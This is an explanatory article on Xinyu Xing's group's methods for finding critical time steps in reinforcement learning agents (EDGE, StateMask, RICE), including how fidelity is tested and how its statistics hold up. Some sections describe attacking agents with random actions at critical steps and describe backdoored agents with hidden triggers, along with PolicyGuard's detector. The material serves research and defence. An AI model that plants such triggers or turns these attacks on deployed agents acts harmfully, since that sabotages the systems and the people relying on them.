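# EDGE and RICE: Xinyu Xing's work on explaining and improving reinforcement learning agents

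## The question: which moments decide an agent's success or failure

Xinyu Xing is a computer scientist at Northwestern University who works on computer security and on explaining how trained AI agents behave. He and his co-authors built EDGE (2021) and RICE (2024), two methods for agents trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided only by a numerical score. EDGE identifies the moments in an agent's behaviour that matter most for the result. RICE trains the agent further from such moments to improve its performance.

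### Learning to play Pong

The Atari game Pong, a simple two-dimensional version of table tennis, illustrates the question. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in its experiments where the learning program controls the right-hand paddle and a player built into the game controls the left.

The learning program is called the agent. At every time step, it receives the state, a description of the game at that moment (here, an 84-by-84-pixel image of the screen), and picks an action: move the paddle up, move it down, or leave it where it is. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick. In deep reinforcement learning, the kind discussed here, the policy is a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs an action or a probability for each possible action. An episode is one complete run from a starting state to the end. Cheng and colleagues stop the game as soon as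 either side misses the ball, so each episode is a single rally. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the opponent misses and 0 if the agent does.

Training has the agent play many rallies and adjusts the network so that actions that tended to bring reward become more likely. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm that both StateMask and RICE use, limits these adjustments to small steps because large ones make training unstable. Each rally begins in a state drawn from a starting-state distribution, which gives the probability of starting in each state.

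This loop produces a network full of numbers that plays Pong well or badly, but no reasons for its moves. The reward also provides little information, since a rally of 200 steps yields one number, on the last step. If the agent loses, the final frame shows the ball going past the paddle, but the paddle may already have been too far away for several steps, and the move that took it out of position may have come even earlier. Most of the 200 actions probably made no difference, yet the zero at the end applies equally to all of them. Training copes with this by averaging over huge numbers of episodes, but a developer who wants to know why this particular rally went wrong has only one episode to work from.

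Some games give rewards throughout an episode. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, it earns a point for every step the pole stays up. For games like this, *EDGE* adds up the rewards and treats the total as the episode's final reward. "Final reward" therefore means the win or loss in Pong and the total in CartPole.

### Explaining an action, explaining a result

Before EDGE, most research on explaining such agents dealt with one action at a time, usually by producing a saliency map, an overlay that marks the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent's choice. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes an early example from 2018, in which researchers altered the pixels of Atari frames and observed how the agent's policy changed.

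A saliency map for a competent Pong agent would probably highlight the ball and the paddle. Seeing what the map highlights is useful, especially if it is something else. But the map could highlight the ball and the paddle just as brightly in a frame where the agent's move could not affect the outcome, and 200 such maps would not show where the agent lost the rally.

The other approach ranks time steps by their effect on the final reward, instead of looking at pixels. Cheng and colleagues point out that in Pong, an agent that has just returned the ball can move at random for a while and probably lose nothing, because the ball is flying towards the opponent. Moving at random when the ball is about to reach its own paddle will likely lose it the rally. Time steps of this second kind are called critical time steps, and the agent's states at those steps are called critical states. Gross and Spieker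 (2025), who work at Simula in Norway and are not part of Xing's project, define critical states in nearly the same way in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, as states where the choice of action has a large impact on the rewards the episode accumulates.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them first by whether they explain the agent's policy as a whole, a particular sequence of interactions, or a particular action. A lost rally is a sequence of interactions, so a saliency map for one frame doesn't explain why the agent lost it.

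### Why the value of a state is not its importance

Reinforcement learning already has a quantity that looks as if it might do the job. The value function V gives, for any state s, the total reward the agent can expect from there on if it keeps to its policy:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The rewards at successive steps from s onward are r₀, r₁ and so on, and E is the average over all the ways the game might go. The factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. In Pong, with its single reward at the end and γ close to 1, V(s) is roughly the agent's chance of winning the rally from s. Some earlier explanation methods took the states with the highest V(s) to be the important ones.

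Two states can have the same value even though the agent's action matters in only one of them. Suppose the agent has just hit a difficult shot towards the far corner, and the opponent will miss it nine times in ten whatever the agent does next. In a second state, the ball is coming towards the agent, which wins nine times in ten if it moves up at once and loses if it does anything else. For an agent that reliably moves up, both states have a value of 0.9.

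Seeing the difference requires the action-value function, Q(s, a), which is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The gap in Q between the best and worst actions is 0 when the ball is flying away and 0.9 when it is coming in. Gross and Spieker describe a similar measure. It compares the highest and lowest scores that the policy network assigns to the available actions, and counts a state as critical when the gap exceeds a threshold. Another method, LazyMDP, subtracts the average Q from the highest Q.

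The distinction matters in practice, though its effect varies by game. Cheng and colleagues forced agents to act at random in 10% of their time steps and compared different methods of choosing those steps. In Pong, targeting the highest-value states lowered the agent's win rate by only 0.4 percentage points, while targeting the steps chosen by LazyMDP lowered it by 36 points. In Connect 4, targeting the highest-value states caused the larger drop, 26 points compared with 23 for LazyMDP.

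In *AIRS*, another paper from Xing's group, Yu, Guo and colleagues object to relying on the gap in Q because value functions describe what the agent can expect on average, while the person debugging an agent wants to understand the one episode that actually happened. They add that developers sometimes release a policy without its value function, since the agent does not need it to act. Cheng and colleagues point out that a learned value function tends to give nearly the same number to a run of neighbouring states, which makes it hard to single out the few that count.

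### From software security to agents

Xing came to this work from security. ScholarLink's *Dr. Xinyu Xing* profile lists him as an associate professor of computer science at Northwestern, specialising in operating-system kernel security, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and AI security. He earned his doctorate at Georgia Tech in 2015 and worked at Penn State before Northwestern.

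In keeping with that background, Xing and his co-authors treat an agent much as an analyst treats a suspicious, undocumented program. They observe its inputs and outputs, look for a weak spot, then try to exploit it and to patch it. EDGE needs only the states, actions and rewards of recorded episodes, not access to the agent's network.

Xing's own reasons for wanting explanations are clearest in Penn State's *CAREER* page, which describes a project he led from October 2021 with funding from the US National Science Foundation. According to the page, an attacker can put a hostile agent into the target agent's environment and lure the target into mistakes, and developers have "few technical approaches to scrutinizing the agent and unveiling its flaws". The plan was to use explanations to find the flaws and then remove them through training. The group's joint papers also make a broader case for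 explanations that is common in this field. Guo and colleagues argue that opaque agents are hard to trust in finance or self-driving cars, and Cheng, Yu and Xing add healthcare, along with the needs of compliance and debugging. Trust is difficult to measure, but experiments can determine whether an explanation helps someone break or repair an agent, and most of the group's experiments test this.

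The papers form a fairly close series, and most share the same few authors. EDGE appeared in 2021 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Its first two authors were Wenbo Guo and Xian Wu, both then at Penn State. EDGE finds critical steps by learning to predict an episode's result.

AIRS (2023), with Jiahao Yu as first author, also predicts the final reward from the sequence of states, but it gives each episode its own set of importance scores. Yu and colleagues tested it on four applications related to security or safety, including self-driving and disguising malware. They used it to find two bugs in the reward function of CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulator for attacks on computer networks, and Microsoft acknowledged the bugs.

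StateMask, by Zelei Cheng, Wu, Yu, Guo, Xing and one other author, followed at NeurIPS the same year and took a different approach, in which a second network learns at which steps the agent's action does not matter. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, ICML 2024) simplified that network and restarted training from the steps it picks out. The idea has since been applied beyond these game-playing agents. *Xinyu Xing*, a page in a bibliography of computer scientists, lists a September 2025 paper on learning from critical steps to improve the reasoning of language models.

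### How to check an explanation

A claim that steps 140 to 149 decided a rally can sound convincing and still be false. Guo and colleagues therefore devised a test of fidelity, which measures whether the steps an explanation picks out actually decided the result. The later papers used this test with small changes.

The test uses a recorded episode in which the explanation method has scored every step by importance. The experimenters take the K highest-scoring steps and find the longest unbroken run among them, say steps 140 to 149. They restart the game and replay the recorded actions through step 139, which brings the agent to the start of the supposedly critical stretch. For the next ten steps they replace the agent's actions with random ones. At step 150 the agent resumes following its own policy until the rally ends, and the experimenters compare the final reward with the original one.

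The game has to be played out after the random actions because a different paddle movement at step 140 changes where the ball is at step 160. Altering ten actions in the recording and leaving the rest as it was would be simpler, but it would produce a game that could never have taken place. If the agent's network has a memory of earlier steps, the experimenters also feed it what happened during the random stretch, so that its memory has no gap when the agent resumes play.

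If the explanation is right, a short burst of random play should change the result a lot. Guo and colleagues put the two requirements into one number:

fidelity score = log(l/T) − log(d/dmax)

In this formula, l is the length of the random stretch, T the length of the whole episode, d the size of the change in final reward, and dmax the largest change possible in that game. A lower score is better. In an invented episode with T = 200, suppose one method picks out a stretch of 10 steps, and random play there changes the reward by the full possible amount, so d/dmax = 1. With natural logarithms, its score is log(0.05) − log(1), or about −3.0. A second method picks out 20 steps, and random play there produces only a quarter of the possible change. Its score is log(0.1) − log(0.25), or about −0.9. The share of the reward that changed was 20 times the share of steps disturbed for the first method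 and 2.5 times for the second. A score of 0 means that the two shares are equal, as when random play through the entire episode changes the reward by the full amount.

A rally of Pong is either won or lost, so one replay gives a d/dmax of 1 or 0, and the logarithm of 0 is undefined. A value like 0.25 can only be an average over several runs, and Cheng and colleagues define d as an average change in the RICE paper.

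RICE also reverses the sign of the formula, writing it as log(d/dmax) − log(l/L), where L is the episode length, so higher is better and the −3.0 above becomes +3.0. StateMask, an earlier paper from the group, had already flipped the sign "for ease of presentation". RICE also selects the stretch differently. It slides a fixed-width window along the episode and takes the position with the highest average importance, instead of taking the longest run among the top K steps. Scores from EDGE and RICE are therefore not quite comparable even after correcting the sign.

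A good score shows that the result depended on what the agent did during that stretch. This is valuable because the evidence comes from intervening in the game, not from how plausible the highlighted frames look. But the score does not show why the action mattered or which action would have been right. The agent may have been tracking the ball, or it may have been repeating a movement that happened to work in training, and random play would ruin both. Since d is an absolute difference, random play that turns a loss into a win counts as much as random play that turns a win into a loss. Cheng and colleagues note in the RICE paper that a state can be critical even though the agent already takes the best action there.

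The test also looks at only one unbroken stretch, so it can misjudge an explanation that blames a defeat on two separate mistakes. Guo and colleagues list this among the things to improve. Cheng and colleagues concede in their 2025 survey that users must still look through the highlighted states and work out the strategy behind them, which is tiring even when the frames are clear.

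## EDGE: predicting the result of an episode and reading off its critical steps

EDGE looks for critical steps by training a model on thousands of recorded episodes to predict the final reward of each. The model's last layer is simple enough to show how much each time step counts towards the prediction, and EDGE presents the steps that count most as the critical ones. Saulières lists only four works that try to find the important parts of an episode. EDGE is the earliest, and two of the others are his own.

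An ordinary neural network could make the same prediction, but that network would then need explaining. Guo and colleagues considered two existing approaches. Saliency methods estimate how much each step affected a trained network's output, but these estimates contain errors. Attention networks have importance scores built in, but they use the scores to scale each step before a second network processes the sequence, so the scores may poorly reflect how that second network uses the steps. EDGE applies its importance scores at the very end, where only a weighted sum remains.

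### From recorded episodes to a predicted result

Guo and colleagues downloaded agents trained by other researchers and ran them with different random seeds. This gave them 21,500 training episodes of Pong and more than 31,000 for each of two other games. For every episode they kept the states, the actions and the final reward, and they padded the shorter ones so that all had 200 steps.

The first part of the model is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has processed. At each step t, it takes in the state and the action and outputs a short list of numbers, hₜ. The summary carries over between steps, so hₜ reflects the earlier steps as well as the current one. A small extra network converts the list from the last step into another list, e, which describes the whole episode.

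Next comes a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates unknown quantities by assuming that similar cases have similar values. Here the unknown quantities are scores, one for each step of each episode. The Gaussian process treats all the scores as following a joint normal distribution, and a formula known as the kernel sets the covariance of any two scores, meaning how closely they vary together. EDGE's kernel has two parts:

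k = αt²kt + αe²ke

Both kt and ke equal 1 for identical inputs and fall towards 0 as the inputs become less similar. kt compares the lists h of two steps, which can come from the same episode or from different ones. ke compares the lists e of the two episodes, so its value is the same for every pair of steps drawn from them. The model learns the sizes of αt and αe during training. Two steps from different Pong rallies tend to get similar scores if the ball is approaching the paddle in a similar way, and even more similar scores if the whole rallies were alike.

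In Pong, the trained ke sorted the episodes into two groups, the wins and the losses. The model was trained only to tell wins from losses, and e comes from the last step, when the game is over, so this result is less surprising than Guo and colleagues found it.

An exact calculation would compare every step with every other, and the computation required grows with the cube of the number of steps, which is 4.3 million in the Pong recordings. EDGE therefore learns a small set of representative points, called inducing points (100 for Pong), and compares the steps with those. It also uses variational inference, which approximates a probability distribution that is too hard to compute by fitting a simpler one to it as closely as possible.

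Finally, a linear layer multiplies the score f of each step by a weight w and adds up the results:

predicted final reward = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T

Each step's weight is its importance. In games that end in a win or a loss, the layer has one set of weights for each result and converts the two totals into probabilities. A penalty during training pushes unneeded weights towards zero, so fewer steps stand out as important.

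Suppose an invented game has four steps, with trained weights of 0.1, 0, 0.8 and 0.3. In one episode, the Gaussian process produces scores of 1.0, 0.5, 2.0 and 1.0. The predicted final reward is 0.1 + 0 + 1.6 + 0.3 = 2.0, mostly from step 3. In another episode, the scores are 1.0, 2.0, −1.0 and 1.0, and the prediction is 0.1 + 0 − 0.8 + 0.3 = −0.4. EDGE ranks step 3 first in both episodes because it has the largest weight, even though it raised the prediction in the first and lowered it in the second. Step 2 has a weight of zero, so its higher score in the second episode doesn't affect the prediction.

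### One weight per step number

In this standard version, EDGE attaches its weights to step numbers and uses the same weights for every episode. If the largest weight for a lost Pong rally is at step 140, EDGE marks step 140 as critical in every lost rally, whether the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle or is moving away from it. Guo and colleagues call this a global explanation. It can work because an agent's games usually start from similar states and follow the same policy, so similar things happen at similar times. It would work badly for an agent whose decisive moments come at very different times in different games.

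Guo and colleagues also measured how much each method's explanation changed when they added a little random noise to an episode. EDGE got a perfect score because its shared weights are fixed, so its explanation stays the same whatever the input.

EDGE can explain a single episode in two ways. One starts from the steps with the largest shared weights and uses kt to find other steps in that episode that correlate strongly with them. The other replaces the shared weights with a small neural network that produces new weights for each episode. In Guo and colleagues' tests, this second version predicted results slightly less accurately (98.9% against 99.7% in one game), and the steps it picked had slightly lower fidelity. They suspect that the extra network overfitted, learning quirks of the training episodes that did not carry over to new ones.

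In its 2021 design, EDGE uses one trained model for all the episodes and produces an explanation in about a hundredth of a second at most. In the StateMask paper, Cheng and colleagues later criticised EDGE for needing a separate model for every new episode, but that does not match the 2021 design.

### Fidelity in three games

Besides Pong, the main experiments used two games between simulated humanoids in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker and cross a finish line. In Kick-And-Defend, a kicker tries to shoot a ball past a keeper. The runner and the kicker were the agents to be explained.

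Guo and colleagues compared EDGE with four alternatives that also learn to predict the final reward. Two were recurrent networks, one with saliency scores and one with attention. The other two were Rationale Net, which selects part of the input and predicts from it, and Rudder, which divides the predicted reward among the steps. On the fidelity test, EDGE had the best average score in all three games for every number of top steps tested.

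In Pong, the saliency method was at a disadvantage because its underlying network was so biased towards predicting wins that it could not recognise losses. Its scores could therefore hardly show what separates the two. EDGE's results were a little weaker in two simpler games, CartPole and Pendulum (swinging a pendulum upright), where it had the best fidelity in most but not all settings. Guo and colleagues write that EDGE predicted the final reward most accurately in both games, but their figures for Pendulum give it an average error of 0.009, higher than three of the four alternatives. When the group retested EDGE for the StateMask paper, its fidelity was low, which Cheng and colleagues attributed to the model's limited capacity and the errors in its predictions.

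The steps EDGE highlights often look sensible. In a Pong rally the agent won, EDGE highlighted the moments when the agent hit the ball, which bounced off the side into a corner the opponent could barely reach. In a rally the agent lost, the highlighted steps were the last few, when it missed the ball. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agent lost because it was out of position.

One risk of learning from prediction is that a step can reveal the result without having decided it, and EDGE's weights do not distinguish the two. In the losing rally, the last few steps predict the result very well because the ball is already going past the paddle. The fidelity test can distinguish them, because random moves made after the rally is lost do not change the result.

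### Attacking, repairing and protecting an agent

Guo and colleagues then tested whether the explanations were useful. To attack the agent, they found the 30 step numbers that were most often critical in 2,000 games it had won. They then made the agent act at random at those steps in 500 new games. In Pong, this cut its win rate by 65.47 percentage points.

The best alternative, the saliency method, cut it by 30.33 points even though its network could not recognise a loss. This suggests that random moves at almost any 30 steps do some damage, but the experiment had no control with randomly chosen steps to measure how much. Still, EDGE clearly identified steps that mattered in Pong, because attacking only 10 of them produced a drop of 61.87 points, compared with 13.20 for the best alternative. In the other two games, EDGE's lead with 30 steps was less than three points.

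A much simpler attack did nearly as well in Pong. It picks the steps with the widest gap between the probabilities that the policy gives to its most and least likely actions. Guo and colleagues found that random moves at 30 of these steps cut the win rate by 62.33 points, and at 10 of them by 50.34. Anyone who can see the policy's probabilities may therefore have little need for EDGE in this game, although EDGE has the advantage of working from recordings alone.

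Guo and colleagues repaired the agent using games it had lost. They replayed each one 10 times, with random actions during five consecutive critical steps. When a replay ended in a win, they saved the states and random actions from those steps in a look-up table. The agent then took the saved action whenever it reached a state in the table, and otherwise followed its original policy. Over 500 games, the win rate rose by 2.75 percentage points in Pong, 2.91 in You-Shall-Not-Pass and 1.21 in Kick-And-Defend.

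These gains are small, and a larger table did not reliably increase them. With 20 replays per lost game, the improvement in Pong grew to 4.84 points, but with 30 it shrank to 0.80. The same state can occur both in games the agent would lose and in games it would win, so a saved action that turns a loss into a win can also do the reverse, and a larger table interferes in more games. Guo and colleagues also tried using the table only 14% of the time. This reduced the damage from the worst tables, but it cut EDGE's own gain in Pong to 1.28 points.

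The Pong results also seem inconsistent. Guo and colleagues explain that the saliency method found no successful replays, so its table was empty and its effect was zero, yet they report changes of between −1.13 and −2.38 points for it. If the table was empty, the "repaired" agent was the same as the original, and those changes are chance variation almost as large as the improvement from EDGE's repair.

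EDGE also tried a more permanent repair, training the policy network to imitate the saved actions (behaviour cloning). This barely worked, because the network often forgot what it had learned before. The saved actions cover only a few states, but changing the network's parameters to fit them can change its behaviour in all the others. RICE later repaired agents through further reinforcement learning instead.

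EDGE was most successful when used to defend an agent against an adversary. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, other researchers had trained an adversarial blocker to win by deliberately falling to the ground. This behaviour is so unfamiliar to the runner that the runner often falls over too. In games the runner lost, EDGE gave the highest weights to the steps where the blocker did this, and those steps mattered less in games the runner won. Guo and colleagues guessed that the runner would do better without seeing the blocker at the critical steps, so they removed the blocker from its observations there. The runner's win rate rose by 35.30 percentage points. They did not try hiding the blocker for the whole game, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depended on choosing the right steps, although hiding it at the steps chosen by other methods helped less.

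### How reliable the comparisons are

Guo and colleagues ran each of these experiments three times and tested whether EDGE's lead over each alternative could be due to chance. The p-value is the probability of a lead at least this large if EDGE were no better, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The table compares EDGE with whichever alternative came closest.

| Use | Game | Change in win rate with EDGE (points) | Closest alternative (points) | p-value |
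|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Pong | −65.47 | −30.33 (saliency) | 0.003 |
| Attack | You-Shall-Not-Pass | −35.13 | −33.93 (attention) | 0.35 |
| Attack | Kick-And-Defend | −43.47 | −41.20 (attention) | 0.28 |
| Repair | Pong | +2.75 | +1.89 (Rudder) | 0.29 |
| Repair | You-Shall-Not-Pass | +2.91 | +1.76 (Rudder) | 0.005 |
| Repair | Kick-And-Defend | +1.21 | +1.21 (Rationale Net) | 0.49 |
| Defence | You-Shall-Not-Pass | +35.30 | +25.42 (Rationale Net) | 0.008 |

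EDGE has a statistically significant lead in three of the seven rows. Even those p-values are unreliable, because three runs give a poor estimate of how much the results vary, and one unusual run could change them considerably. The results for the attack on Pong and for the defence are the most convincing, since the differences are large as well as significant.

### Whether people found the explanations helpful

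Guo and colleagues also ran an online survey of 30 people, ten of whom had never heard of explanations for reinforcement learning agents. The survey compared EDGE with the early saliency-map method from 2018.

In the first task, participants watched episodes of You-Shall-Not-Pass played by two agents. One was well trained, while the other had learned to beat only one opponent. Half the participants saw EDGE's explanations and half saw saliency maps. With EDGE, 11 of 15 picked out the well-trained agent, compared with 10 of 15 who saw saliency maps.

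The reported p-value of 0.456 is based only on people who were right and also said the explanation had helped (7 in the EDGE group and 5 in the other). Comparing 11 with 10 directly gives a p-value of about 0.69. Neither comparison shows a statistically significant difference, and because nobody did the task without an explanation, the study cannot show whether either method helped.

In the second task, all 30 participants saw the same episodes with both kinds of explanation and were asked which was more useful for understanding why the agent had won or lost. Of the 30, 21 chose EDGE. Guo and colleagues give a p-value of 0.008, but that is the probability of 22 or more people choosing EDGE if the two methods were equally popular. The probability of 21 or more is about 0.021, which is still below 0.05. The preference is probably real, but the question measured which explanation people preferred,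 not how well they understood the agent.

### Reusing the model to detect backdoors

EDGE can only be as good as its recordings. In their 2025 survey, Cheng and colleagues point out that the fidelity of such methods depends heavily on the quality of the episodes collected in advance, which limits what they can show about states that the recordings do not include. Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, turned this weakness to use. (This is Junfeng Guo of the University of Maryland, not Wenbo Guo, EDGE's first author.)

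PolicyGuard looks for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker has planted in an agent. The agent plays normally until it encounters a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels in the corner of the screen or a particular movement by an opponent, and then acts in ways that make it fail. PolicyGuard trains EDGE's Gaussian process on 20,000 episodes without triggers. Instead of the step weights, it uses the Gaussian process's variance, which measures how uncertain each score is. The variance is low for steps that resemble the training episodes and higher for unfamiliar ones, so a high variance suggests that a backdoor may be active.

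EDGE's model takes a complete episode as input, but a defender needs a warning during the game. Guo and Huang therefore join the game so far to the remaining steps of each of many recorded episodes. They compute the variance of the current step in each of these artificial episodes and average the middle half of the values.

They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect detection would give 1. PolicyGuard averaged 0.856 in three Atari games with pixel triggers and 0.859 in four two-player games where the opponent's movements were the trigger. STRIP, an existing method, scored higher on the pixel triggers (0.900), but it needs the policy's action probabilities. When Guo and Huang built the backdoor as a separate program alongside the agent's policy, STRIP dropped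 to 0.482, while PolicyGuard scored 0.868.

High variance shows that a step is unusual, but an unusual step may not be malicious. Guo and Huang's proof that backdoored steps have a higher expected variance than normal ones assumes that backdoored steps lie farther from the inducing points, which is most of what it needs to show. In their experiments, detection became much worse once they added enough random noise to the states. The method needs training episodes from an environment known to be free of triggers. It only raises an alarm, so stopping the agent, for example by switching to a safe default action, requires other tools.

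## Mask networks: finding the steps where the agent's action does not matter

EDGE works from recordings, so it can wrongly identify a step as decisive when that step only reveals the result. StateMask instead experiments on the agent by training a second neural network, the mask network, to replace the agent's moves with random ones wherever this doesn't hurt its performance. In Pong, for example, the agent's moves can be random while the ball flies towards the opponent. The critical steps are those where the mask network keeps the agent's move, such as when the ball is arriving at the agent's paddle.

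### How the mask network learns

The mask network is a reinforcement learning agent with only two actions. Cheng and colleagues freeze the original agent's policy and treat that agent as part of the game. At each step, both networks receive the state. The original agent picks a move, and the mask network outputs 0 to keep that move or 1 to replace it with a random one. After training, the probability that the mask network outputs 0 in a state serves as that state's importance.

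The method can treat the agent as a black box that returns an action for any state. But unlike EDGE, it has to train in a simulator, which took 20 million steps for You-Shall-Not-Pass and 80 million for the strategy game StarCraft II.

Training tries to minimise the difference

|η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|

where η is the total reward an agent can expect from an episode. The difference counts in both directions. If random moves make the agent play better, they have changed something that mattered, just as they have if they make it play worse.

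The absolute value makes training unstable. PPO can raise or lower a reward, but the right direction here depends on which agent's reward is currently higher. The obvious method is to check this after each round of training and move the masked agent's reward toward the other agent's. Near the target, updates that are slightly too large overshoot in one direction and then the other, and training may never settle.

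Cheng and colleagues therefore limit how far each update can go. Suppose the original agent wins 80% of its games and the masked agent currently wins 70%. Any new win rate between 70% and 90% leaves the gap no larger than it was. In general, the new reward must satisfy

η(old mask) ≤ η(new mask) ≤ 2η(original agent) − η(old mask)

So the method maximises the masked agent's reward, subject to this upper limit and to a second limit on how much the mask network can change at once. A weight called λ enforces the upper limit by growing whenever the reward exceeds it. Training can still change direction and push the reward down, but only once λ has grown past 1. Cheng and colleagues prove that the gap never grows under these conditions, although the program they ran only approximates some of them. In their plots, the gap shrinks steadily in all ten games.

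A mask network that always outputs 0 never changes the agent's actions, so it achieves a perfect gap of zero. To rule this out, the method also requires a minimum average amount of masking, implemented as a small bonus for masking with weight w. Oddly, Cheng and colleagues set w to 0 in five of the ten games, so nothing in those games rewarded masking. They report that fidelity hardly depended on w in the two games where they varied it.

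### Tests in ten games

The ten games are the five from the EDGE experiments, StarCraft II, three board games (Connect 4, Tic-Tac-Toe and Breakthrough) and DouDizhu, a Chinese card game in which one player, the landlord, competes against two others. Over 500 runs per game, masking changed the agent's reward by 5.17% on average, from nothing in CartPole to 14.98% in DouDizhu. The masks therefore did little damage, but this is weaker evidence that they found the unimportant steps. A network that masked no steps would change the reward by 0%, and Cheng and colleagues plot the share of masked steps for only two games.

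The fidelity test is more informative. StateMask scored higher than EDGE and two methods based on value functions (Value-max, which picks the highest-value states, and LazyMDP) in every game and at every number of top steps. But StateMask had an advantage, because the test measures how much random actions change the reward, which is very close to what the mask network is trained on.

Attacks on the agent gave a similar ranking. Replacing the agent's actions with random ones at the 10% of steps StateMask chose cut the win rate by 84.90 percentage points in Pong and 88.73 in Breakthrough, where no other method lowered it by more than 18.90. StateMask also had a clear lead in CartPole, Pendulum and Tic-Tac-Toe, but in the other five games its lead was about seven points or less. In Kick-And-Defend, StateMask and LazyMDP were nearly tied at 10% (28.37 and 28.33 points), and Value-max was slightly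 ahead at 30%.

A step can predict the outcome even when the agent's action there doesn't affect it, as one StarCraft II game shows. The agent won with an early attack, and StateMask marked the opening steps, where the agent built up its army, as critical. It marked the last steps as unimportant, even though they would predict the win almost perfectly. By then the opposing army was gone, and the agent's units would destroy the remaining buildings without orders.

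Cheng and colleagues also surveyed 41 people, 29% of them experts or published researchers in the field. The participants watched videos of Kick-And-Defend with the critical steps highlighted by each of the four methods, and chose the explanation that best matched their intuition. When the agent was near-optimal, 71% chose StateMask, and when it was sub-optimal, 59% did, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Cheng and colleagues conclude that StateMask helps people understand an agent's policy, but the question measured which explanation people preferred rather than how well they understood the policy, as did the second task in the EDGE survey.

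### The retest of EDGE

EDGE did badly in some of these comparisons. Its attack on You-Shall-Not-Pass lowered the runner's win rate by only 2.64 points, compared with 35.13 in EDGE's own paper. But the two attacks differed in size. Guo and colleagues attacked a fixed number of steps in episodes of up to 200, while Cheng and colleagues attacked a percentage of each episode. The table gives the change in win rate, in percentage points, for all the sizes they tried.

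| Game | Guo and colleagues: 10, 20 and 30 steps | Cheng and colleagues: 10%, 20% and 30% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | −61.87, −64.00, −65.47 | −63.04, −65.73, −71.07 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −9.60, −29.33, −35.13 | −2.64, −6.87, −11.68 |
| Kick-And-Defend | −8.67, −33.40, −43.47 | −10.46, −28.51, −37.25 |

In a 200-step episode, 10% is 20 steps, so it is fairer to compare the 2.64 with 29.33, or with 9.60 if the episodes were half as long. A gap remains in either case, and raising the share to 30% does not close it.

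The results for the other two games agree fairly well, so Cheng and colleagues probably didn't run EDGE wrongly throughout. Both groups also took their runner from the same public collection of agents. One difference that might matter is that Cheng and colleagues ranked steps by the absolute size of EDGE's scores, so a step with a large negative score counted as critical. The papers don't give enough information to explain the different result in You-Shall-Not-Pass. It is best treated as a failed replication in one game and weak evidence that EDGE's explanations are poor in general.

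EDGE's low fidelity is more likely to come from its fixed weights than from long episodes. It gives each step number one weight, but the decisive turn in a card game depends on the deal. Cheng and colleagues partly blame long episodes, which they believe EDGE's statistical model cannot handle, and cite StateMask's especially large lead in fidelity in StarCraft II and DouDizhu. But DouDizhu games are short, since the landlord starts with only 20 cards, and EDGE's attack there still caused a drop of only 0.25 points, against 29.94 for StateMask. In the StarCraft II attack, EDGE was close behind StateMask (70 points against 83, with wide variation between runs).

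They also object that EDGE must build a new model for every episode, but even their own supplement describes EDGE as a global method with negligible explanation time. Most of the time goes into training, which took about 12 hours for Pong at the speed Guo and colleagues report. EDGE, like StateMask, needs this training only once per agent.

### RICE's simpler mask network

In the RICE paper, Cheng and colleagues removed the absolute value by assuming that in every state, a random action is on average no better than the agent's own. The usual measure for this is the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better action a is than the agent's average behaviour in state s.

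A standard result in reinforcement learning states that the difference in reward between two policies depends on the average advantage of the actions that the new policy takes. Where the mask network keeps the agent's action, the average advantage is zero by definition. Where it substitutes a random action, the assumption makes the average zero or negative. The masked agent can therefore never do better than the original, and closing the gap between them simply means getting the masked agent's reward as high as possible. Ordinary PPO can do this, with a small bonus α for each masked step so that the network does not just output 0 everywhere:

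R′ = R + α · mask

R is the game's reward, and mask is 1 if the action was random and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.0001 and an episode of 200 steps, the total bonus is at most 0.02. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, a perfectly trained mask network will lower the win rate by at most two percentage points, because a larger drop would outweigh the bonus.

The RICE paper gives α as 0.0001 in its table of settings but 0.01 in the accompanying text. In a 200-step game of Pong, the larger value would allow a bonus of up to 2, which is more than a win is worth, so the guarantee would be meaningless. The discrepancy matters much less in the games that RICE used. An episode of HalfCheetah, a running simulation, lasts 1,000 steps and earned the agent about 2,024 points, so even the larger α adds a bonus of at most 10. This may be why fidelity barely changed when Cheng and colleagues varied α.

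RICE compared the two mask networks on eight tasks, four with simulated robots and one each in cryptocurrency mining, network defence, driving and disguising malware. The networks had similar fidelity, and both did better than choosing steps at random, a control that the earlier attack experiments lacked. With the same number of training samples, the new version took 16.8% less time to train on average. On the driving task, training time fell from about 30 hours to 25. The saving is useful but modest, and the main gain is that the new method is much easier to program.

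### When random actions are better than the agent's

RICE's assumption is too strong because it covers every state. A trained agent usually beats a random one over a whole episode, but it can still reliably do the wrong thing in particular states. Suppose a Pong agent always moves up when a low ball approaches. A random move would sometimes save the rally, so a mask network that maximises reward will mask the agent's action there. It will then score the state as unimportant, even though this is where the agent loses.

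Cheng and colleagues had already observed this problem in the StateMask paper. They tested an alternative called PPOMask, which maximises the masked agent's reward directly. They used weaker agents in four games, and three of these agents were taken from halfway through training. The masked agents played better than the originals, but the explanations had lower fidelity than StateMask's. In Breakthrough, masking with PPOMask changed the reward by 28.57%, compared with 12.89% for StateMask.

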